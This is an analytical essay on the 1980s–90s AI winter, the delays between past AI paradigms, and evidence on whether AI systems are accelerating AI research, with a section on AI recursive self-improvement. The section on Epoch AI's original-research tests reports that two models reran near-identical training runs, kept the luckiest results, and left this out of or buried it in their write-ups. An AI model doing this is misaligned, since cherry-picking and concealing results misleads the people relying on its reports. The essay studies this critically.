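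According to the National Research Council, total federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986 and then grew much more slowly, to $274 million in 1988. So government funding was still rising a year after the Lisp market collapsed. DARPA's own spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, but civilian agencies increased theirs by about the same amount.

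The large projects were already in trouble. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. Federal budget cuts added to the pressure on AI research. DARPA redirected computing research towards supercomputers for problems such as weather forecasting. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

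The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 without reaching its main goals. The worst case that Drew McDermott described in 1984 had largely come true, although some expert system companies survived and Japan kept its project going until 1992.

Strategic Computing produced useful results. Its speech recognition work progressed well, and later autonomous vehicles built on its research at Carnegie Mellon. The American military used a planning program called DART to move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A former director of the agency reportedly said that DART alone justified everything it had ever spent on AI. By that account, AI research had repaid its cost, but funding still fell because sponsors compared the results with what researchers had promised.

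The initiative is also a precedent for the view that present methods lack something fundamental. DARPA bet that faster hardware would make existing methods work, and its flagship vehicle still failed. DARPA gave up on the vehicle after only about four years, and the computers of 1987 were extremely slow by later standards, which weakens this evidence. But hand-written rules did not succeed later either, even on much faster computers. Vehicles that could drive themselves on public roads came only after researchers adopted methods that learn from data.

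### How long the second winter lasted

A widely used chronology that Haigh quotes dates the second winter to 1987–1993, while others extend it to 2000. Haigh himself calls it a "two-decade slump". The dates differ because each fits a different indicator:

| Indicator | Peak | Lowest point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of Lisp machines | Before 1987 | Early 1990s | None |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s |
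| Mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books | 1980s | After 2010 | After 2010 |
| Turing Awards for AI | Last award in 1994 | No awards from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |
| American patents related to AI | No fall from 1985 to 1996 | None | Not needed |
| AI funding and publications in South Korea | No fall in the late 1980s and early 1990s | None | Not needed |

An end date of 1993 fits the commercial crash. By then most of the Lisp companies had failed and the Fifth Generation project was over, so few large collapses were left to come. But AI had not recovered, and conference attendance kept falling for another six years. An end date of 2000 roughly matches when attendance stopped falling. If the winter lasted until attendance fully recovered, it ended in the early 2010s. Measured from 1987, the winter lasted 6, 13 or about 25 years, depending on which end date is used.

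Conference attendance is probably the best of these indicators of researchers' interest, because attending takes time and money. But the total depends on which conferences one counts. Haigh notes that two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, while about a dozen specialised ones shared its researchers by the early 2010s. Many people who worked on machine learning also didn't think of themselves as AI researchers.

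Mentions in books make the winter look even longer, but they exaggerate it because much of the research went by other names, such as "machine learning". In 2010, the term appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still declining.

The Turing Award is a poor guide to when a winter began or ended. No AI researcher won it from 1976 to 1993, an 18-year gap that includes the whole boom of the 1980s and is longer than the 16-year gap from 1995 to 2010. The award also comes long after the work. Judea Pearl won in 2011 mainly for research he had published by 1988, and the three 2018 winners did some of their most important work during the winter.

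The patent figures show no winter. The National Research Council found that the number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Part of the increase came from a change in the rules on patenting algorithms, but companies such as IBM, Hitachi and Motorola would not have patented technology they considered worthless.

University teaching of AI held up too. Haigh reports that a 1991 model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study. He found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. The shortage of grants mostly hurt graduate students and early-career researchers.

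Histories of the winter also concentrate on the United States and Britain. South Korean AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American companies were abandoning the field. South Korea's AI sector was too small to offset the American losses, but its growth shows that disappointment with AI in one country need not spread everywhere. Worldwide figures might show a smaller decline than the American ones do.

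For most purposes, the most reasonable dates for the field's decline are 1987 to about 2000, and the field took another decade or so to regain its earlier size. The longer period, including the recovery, is the better guide to how long a startup would struggle to raise money. For a forecast of AGI, the right period depends on what happened to AI systems during those years.

### Whether AI itself stalled

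Nobody has a measure like the time horizon for the 1980s and 1990s, so it is impossible to say exactly how fast the best systems improved. The perception is gloomy, though. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) puts 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs on a common scale from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest). The charts generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter with little innovation.

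The things that improved do not fit that picture. One was reasoning about uncertainty, which expert systems handled badly, often with confidence scores that their designers had chosen arbitrarily. In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which connect possible causes and effects with probabilities and update those probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a symptom appears in 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. The probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, because healthy people are so much more common. A simple rule that inferred the disease from the symptom would usually be wrong. A Bayesian network can carry out this kind of probability calculation across many connected facts.

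Within a few years, these methods changed research and teaching. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them a central place and became the standard introduction to AI. In 1993, Microsoft started a research project that used Bayesian networks to guess when someone needed help with a program. This work became the basis of the assistant in Office 97, which put probabilistic AI on millions of computers.

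Other advances were easier to see. In 1984, a mainframe needed all night to transcribe a sentence of speech, but by 1997 dictation software was available for home computers. That same year, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. By the early 2000s, millions of robotic vacuum cleaners were in use, sold by a company that the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks had founded with his students.

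Some research also went uncounted because researchers published it under another name. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe a surge of research between 2000 and 2010 on the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on the internet so that programs could reason about it and act for their users. None of the 16 charts includes it, even though it relied on logic and knowledge representation, the traditional concerns of AI. The surge is weak evidence that AI was becoming more capable, because interest faded before such programs came into wide use.

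Practical uses of AI improved steadily in the 1990s, but the field made very little visible progress towards general intelligence. In 1991 Brooks wrote that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". He saw researchers retreating into specialised problems, and the successes of the next decade were nearly all specialised. Deep Blue played chess and dictation software transcribed speech, but neither could do the other's task.

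The loss of funding may even have helped researchers try new approaches. Haigh thinks that AI became more varied in the 1990s because people lost faith in the dominant methods. Researchers explored evolving programs, insect-like robots and neural networks alongside Bayesian methods. This supports the hope that a stall would make people more willing to test neglected ideas. But many of those researchers had secure university jobs, and a company that needs revenue might react differently. Most of their ideas also did not lead towards general intelligence, and fewer grants meant fewer people worked on the ones that did.

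AI could keep improving through the winter of the 1990s partly because computers kept improving. Offices and households were buying computers for reasons unrelated to AI, so processing power and storage became cheaper even as interest in AI fell. By the early 1990s, ordinary machines could run statistical language programs that would once have required a mainframe. Today AI companies are among the main customers for the most advanced chips, so a fall in AI funding would slow the growth of computing power, which did not happen in the 1990s winter.

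## How long earlier new approaches took to arrive

If AGI needs a new paradigm, the delay consists of discovery time (the wait until somebody finds the key idea) and the development time that follows. Past approaches differ enormously on both, as the table shows. In the table, discovery time starts with the earlier method or system that the new idea improved on.

| New approach | What it improved on | Key idea | Discovery time | Leading system | Development time |
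|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks with many layers | Perceptron, 1958 | Backpropagation, 1970 | 12 years | Image recognition, 2012 | 42 years |
| Statistical language methods | Rule-based translation, 1954 | Learning word probabilities from text, 1970s | 16 to 25 years | Mainstream in research by about 1992 | 13 to 22 years |
| Transformers | Neural translation, 2014 | Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
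| Reasoning models | GPT-3, 2020 | Writing out the steps, 2022 | 2 years | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 2 years |

Every row includes at least one debatable date, and some of the alternatives change the answer by decades.

### Neural networks

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to recognise simple patterns by adjusting a single layer of weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can and cannot do.

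For example, suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. It switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0. The two cases in which it should switch on require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two cases in which it should stay off require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b work for all four cases.

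Minsky and Papert proved a general limit on perceptrons whose fixed detectors each look at part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark pixels is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at every pixel. They doubted that adding trainable layers would help much, but they did not prove that it wouldn't. Researchers already knew that networks with extra layers could represent these patterns, but nobody had an efficient way to train them.

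Backpropagation solved that problem. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers, so that the output is y = w₂f(w₁x). The effect of the first weight on the error E is

∂E/∂w₁ = ∂E/∂y × w₂ × f′(w₁x) × x

The training program has already calculated ∂E/∂y for the last layer, so it can reuse the result. In a full network, finding the effect of every weight takes one backward pass, which uses about as much computation as running the network once. Measuring these effects by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run for each weight.

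Several people found backpropagation before the field adopted it. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) credits Seppo Linnainmaa with the first efficient general version in 1970, though Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos set out a formal version in 1974 and applied it to neural networks in 1981. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Werbos's work went unappreciated until David Parker, who had reinvented the method, came across it.

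*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the version that caught on. It showed that the middle layers of a network could learn useful features of a task without anyone specifying them. Rumelhart's group heard of Parker's work only after making its own discovery. The 16-year gap between Linnainmaa's work and the 1986 paper was therefore mostly a failure of communication. Few people were working on neural networks, and those who needed the idea did not know it existed.

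Useful products followed within ten years. In 1989 Yann LeCun combined backpropagation with a 1979 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, in which the same small detector scans every part of an image. Cheque-reading machines began using this work in 1996 and at one point handled more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the method did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on.

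Geoffrey Hinton later argued that researchers had misunderstood why backpropagation disappointed them in 1986. His 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give four reasons: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong function inside each unit.

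Most neural networks used an S-shaped activation function whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers the signal can shrink to (1/4)¹⁰, or about one millionth, unless large weights compensate. The early layers then hardly learn. A simpler function, max(0, y), has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is active, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. Sepp Hochreiter identified the problem in 1991, but researchers took much longer to settle on good remedies, partly because each experiment with a deep network was slow.

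Computing power and data came from outside the field. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ordinary processors were badly suited to neural networks because they carry out instructions largely one after another, while a network needs many simple multiplications at once. Graphics chips, designed for video games, can do many multiplications at once. Hinton's students trained their 2012 network, AlexNet, on two of these chips, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor. Even a hundredfold gain equals about 13 years of progress if computers double in speed every two years.

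The images came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009 with 14 million labelled pictures. Li first calculated that labelling them would take more than 18 years. Hiring thousands of people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks cut this to two years. AlexNet, trained on part of this collection, got 16.4% of the test images wrong, against about 26% for the best rival team. Its design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in one of his networks from 1998.

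Unpopularity probably did little to delay neural networks in the last few years before AlexNet. In 2006 Nvidia announced software for using its graphics chips in other fields, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition three years after the dataset appeared. The earlier delay is harder to judge, because a popular field might have adapted chips and collected images sooner. Hinton moved between four research institutions from 1976 to 1986 because so few places wanted work on neural networks.

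### Statistical speech recognition

In the 1970s, most researchers thought that a computer would need a great deal of knowledge about the world to handle language. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a problem of probability instead. Given a recorded sound A, their approach amounts to finding the words W that maximise

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability of the words themselves. "Write a letter" and "right a letter" sound identical, so the first term is the same for both. The second is higher for "write a letter" because "write" comes before "a letter" far more often in ordinary English.

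Estimating these probabilities takes a lot of text, and little was available in electronic form. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's largest source was its own legal files, which held 100 million words it had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984, the IBM system that needed all night for each sentence could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000.

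The key idea was in place by then, and most of the remaining delay was due to slow processing. Taking eight hours to transcribe a five-second sentence is almost 6,000 times too slow for live dictation. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have become about 400 times faster by 1997, when home computers could take dictation. More efficient programs must have provided much of the remaining speedup.

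Unpopularity delayed adoption more than it delayed the research. Most AI researchers ignored statistical speech recognition, but IBM's funding was enough to keep it going. The company hoped that speech recognition would create a market for its mainframes. Other language researchers adopted statistical methods only by about 1992, after IBM had also got impressive results in translation.

### Transformers and reasoning models

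The transformer had a much easier start. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le built a neural translation system in which one network read a sentence and another wrote the translation. The system took less than one person-year of work, according to Hinton's slides, and beat the best existing system on its test data. Other researchers then added attention, a way for the network to focus on the most relevant words. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer around attention alone.

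Earlier language networks, including the widely used long short-term memory (LSTM) design of 1997, had to read text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words in a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. It set records in translation immediately, so its development time on that task was almost zero. In the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, researchers mainly scaled up the models and trained them to follow instructions.

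Reasoning models took even less time to arrive. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that large language models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to reason this way, in September 2024.

The learning method itself is much older. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* traces it to policy-gradient methods, introduced in 1992, which make a program more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Counting from then gives a development time of 32 years, but most of that was a wait for better language models, because the method could not train a model to reason until models sometimes reasoned correctly and could be rewarded for it.

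### How far to trust the dates

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* covers a larger sample of six well-known advances between 1994 and 2015, including Deep Blue's chess victory, Watson's quiz win and a program that learned to play Atari games. At the time of each advance, the key algorithm was on average about 18 years old, while the key dataset was less than three. The article infers that data may have been the bottleneck, and that good algorithms often sit unused in old papers.

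The comparison leaves out computing power, which was also growing throughout those years. It also attributes the advance to the dataset because the dataset came last. Researchers often build a dataset because they think a problem has become solvable, so its release can be a sign of progress as well as a cause.

Both samples are small and contain only successes. They exclude any idea from 1990 that would transform AI only in 2040, as well as the many ideas that will never work. Their average delays therefore underestimate how long a promising idea will take.

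Some of the apparent fall in delays, from 42 years to two, would show up even if development had not become any faster. As of 2026, the table can include an idea from 2017 only if it took nine years or less to arrive, while an idea from 1970 could have taken up to 56.

Hindsight also affects the starting dates. Moving the key idea for neural networks from 1970 to 1986 shortens development from 42 years to 26 and lengthens discovery from 12 to 28. The total stays at 54 years, so it is more reliable than either part. But the split matters a great deal for a forecast. If the key idea for AGI is already in an obscure paper, discovery is in one sense over, even though nobody can yet identify the paper.

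### Where algorithmic progress comes from

The table leaves out thousands of smaller improvements. If these add up to more than the rare large ideas, a field could still advance quickly without a new paradigm. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language model pretraining in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

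Researchers removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. A package of improvements, including the switch from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as computing power C rises, and a transformer's in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a, the transformer's efficiency advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If that exponent were 0.3, for example, a thousandfold increase in computing power would make the advantage about eight times larger without any new ideas.

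Extrapolating to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |

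The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 0.72.

If these figures are right, progress in algorithms has been less steady than it appeared, partly because one large discovery became more valuable each year as developers bought more computing power. This supports the view that large ideas are rare and important. It also suggests that measured progress in algorithms would slow if computing power stopped growing.

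However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that an earlier version of the study extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. The study also stops in 2023 and omits reinforcement learning, which has driven many of the gains since. Epoch AI thinks better data explains recent progress more easily, because models improved over the preceding year even though the computing power used to train them didn't grow much.

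An experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, described in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), supports a large role for data. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, already used a transformer, so the result fits the finding that changes to the model other than the transformer have mattered less. But their models were also small, and some refinements mainly help developers train very large models without failures.

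*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount. The historical record can't show whether this is right, because computing power for AI grew throughout the period.

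### Which delays would recur now

Alexander is right that a method suited to existing chips would not have to wait for computing power the way backpropagation did. Replacing an older method can also be quick once the equipment exists. According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two students needed only a few months in 2009 to match a speech recognition system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade.

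Poorly suited chips could still cause a delay. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that AI companies use. When she wrote, designing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. AI companies can easily afford that now, but they would first need evidence that a new method works, which is hard to get on unsuitable chips.

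Data would be the larger obstacle to some of the abilities that critics say AI lacks. The transformer's developers could use text that was already on the internet. Nobody has a comparable record of people learning a job over months, with every correction they received, or of robots acting in millions of homes. ImageNet took two years to build even though the pictures were already online.

Far more people work on AI than in 1986, so someone with an idea like Werbos's would probably find readers sooner today. But most of the money and computing power goes to one family of methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea whose advantage grows with scale may look ordinary, or even worse than existing methods, in a small test. Someone outside the large companies could therefore have the right idea but lack the computing power to show that it works.

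Based on reasoning models and transformers, two to five years is a reasonable estimate for developing a method that still uses today's chips, text and training software. New hardware would probably add a few years, and collecting data in the physical world could add many more. The time needed to discover a method is much less certain. Large data centres let researchers test more ideas, but slow computers did not cause the 12-year gap between the perceptron and Linnainmaa's method.

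## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

Researchers found backpropagation, the transformer and every other idea behind today's AI without help from AI. AI systems now write much of the code at leading developers. If they could also find a new paradigm, a stall might be much shorter than the historical record suggests.

Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves depends on two abilities. The first is speeding up well-specified work, where somebody has already decided what to build and how to score it. The second is finding a new basic idea, where most of the difficulty is deciding what to try. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

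### How METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

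The public part of the estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

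METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust because Anthropic did not let METR publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The unpublished evidence may not settle the matter either, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

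Anthropic's own figures are similar. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as large but short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures come from Anthropic's data, so they are not an independent check.

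The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case AI systems doing research need not have caused the speedup.

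Mowshowitz argues that data on unreleased models rule out a single jump, because those models kept improving at the faster rate. But nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change in the rate, which would produce the same data. A second doubling of Anthropic's pace would be harder to attribute to a late start.

### Why much faster researchers produce only somewhat faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The growth rate of effective computing power is the sum of the growth rates of training computing power and algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms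 had contributed two thirds of the growth to begin with, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiments). Making progress two to three times faster without more experiments then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

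In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up research, using Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. With weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, research as a whole would go 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

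AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose, and researchers now ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. If these two effects account for half of the code, the gain in a researcher's output falls from 2.8-fold to 2-fold.

Direct measurements are scarce. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

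It has become hard to compare developers' work with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its controlled experiment with software developers had become unreliable, mainly because more of them refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Asking developers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute, because those in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

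Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing newer work or using a looser standard. The steady index is better evidence than a general remark, but it covers only the period up to October.

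Even at Anthropic, the acceleration from AI has been "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", the company said in April. METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told it they had seen "signs of life".

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

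The steepest acceleration anyone has published is in OpenAI's pretraining. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token rose from 40% at 0.91 to 47% at 0.76.

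*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fits a line with one bend. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

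OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The article also reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents could complete unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

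The ratio looks dramatic, however, because the old rate was unusually slow. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw proposes that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

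The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI's test set is small, and some of its models divide text into tokens differently, which can change the score. Toby Ord has said the bend could be an artefact.

Even a real sevenfold acceleration in loss would not mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, two capability indices show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR has hypothesized that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring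 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining recovered, but weak evidence that AI caused the recovery. It is also a small example of a stall, in which pretraining at one leading company barely improved for almost three years. The company's models still got much better during that time because researchers had found another way to improve them.

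### Tests of original research

Epoch AI has tested the second ability more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. They had to come up with ideas, write the programs, run the experiments and decide when to stop. For comparison, Owen and Bye used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-made technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

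On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After similar amounts of training time, the figure was 15%, and most of that seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and used the luckiest results. If runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Both models noted in their written reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

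Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, so finding the idea was not the only difficulty.

The comparison is harsh on the AI systems because SDPO is a published success, while most ideas that people try fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 chip-hours might not have matched it either. A fairer test would give the same task and budget to several human teams. One technique and two models are also too few to establish how often AI would succeed.

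A second study provides similar evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, models also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

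AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so it clearly can find new ideas in some fields. But this is easier in mathematics because software such as Lean can check proofs automatically, so an AI can make a huge number of attempts and easily discard the failures.

Testing a new training method requires training a model with it. The OpenRSI Index, a set of realistic model-development tasks for AI agents, lists three example tasks whose runs each take between about 5,800 and 20,900 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Even the smallest would need almost twice the budget Epoch AI gave each model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a thousand runs of the largest task would cost about $42 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but not for every idea its agents produce.

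Time is a stricter limit than money. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, according to gw, so a company can do only three or four a year if each depends on the results of the last. Small tests are faster, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea whose advantage grows with scale can look ordinary in them.

Running thousands of AI researchers in parallel helps most when their experiments don't depend on one another. Suppose a project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then goes

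1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

times as fast. If half the time is waiting and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Cotra's square-root rule gives a more hopeful answer, √10 or about 3.2, because it assumes that extra thought can partly replace experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. How far that is possible probably matters more than how many AI researchers a company can run.

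Mathematicians also start with a precise question. They agree, for example, on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No one has stated as precisely what a system that learns on the job must do. Somebody has to turn the complaint into a measurable goal, and a poorly chosen measure would invite the kind of score-fishing that Owen and Bye found.

### Which missing ideas AI could find sooner

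AI is most likely to find an idea quickly if small experiments can show its value. A more efficient replacement for the transformer is one such idea, because the goal is clear and tests give a score within hours or days. So are better ways of choosing training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of recent gains in pretraining.

Current AI systems are also suited to overcoming precise mathematical obstacles. Researchers in the 1960s could have asked how to efficiently calculate each weight's effect on a neural network's error, which is the problem backpropagation solves. A system that can prove long-open conjectures could very probably derive the method if asked. A model trained on most of the scientific literature might also find an answer that people had overlooked, as they did Werbos's.

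Recognising that such a method deserves decades of effort is much harder. Backpropagation gave disappointing results for years after 1986. Most researchers dropped it, as an AI that behaved like Fable 5.1 would have, and it survived because a few stayed convinced. Developers could have some AI systems persist with unpopular ideas, but they would still have to decide which of those ideas deserve large amounts of computing power.

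Only some of the testing of continual learning methods could be done quickly. Developers could simulate an office job, compress months of work into days, and score how much a model improves. AI agents could then search quickly for better methods. It would take longer to find out whether the improvement carried over to real jobs, because employers and colleagues work at human speed.

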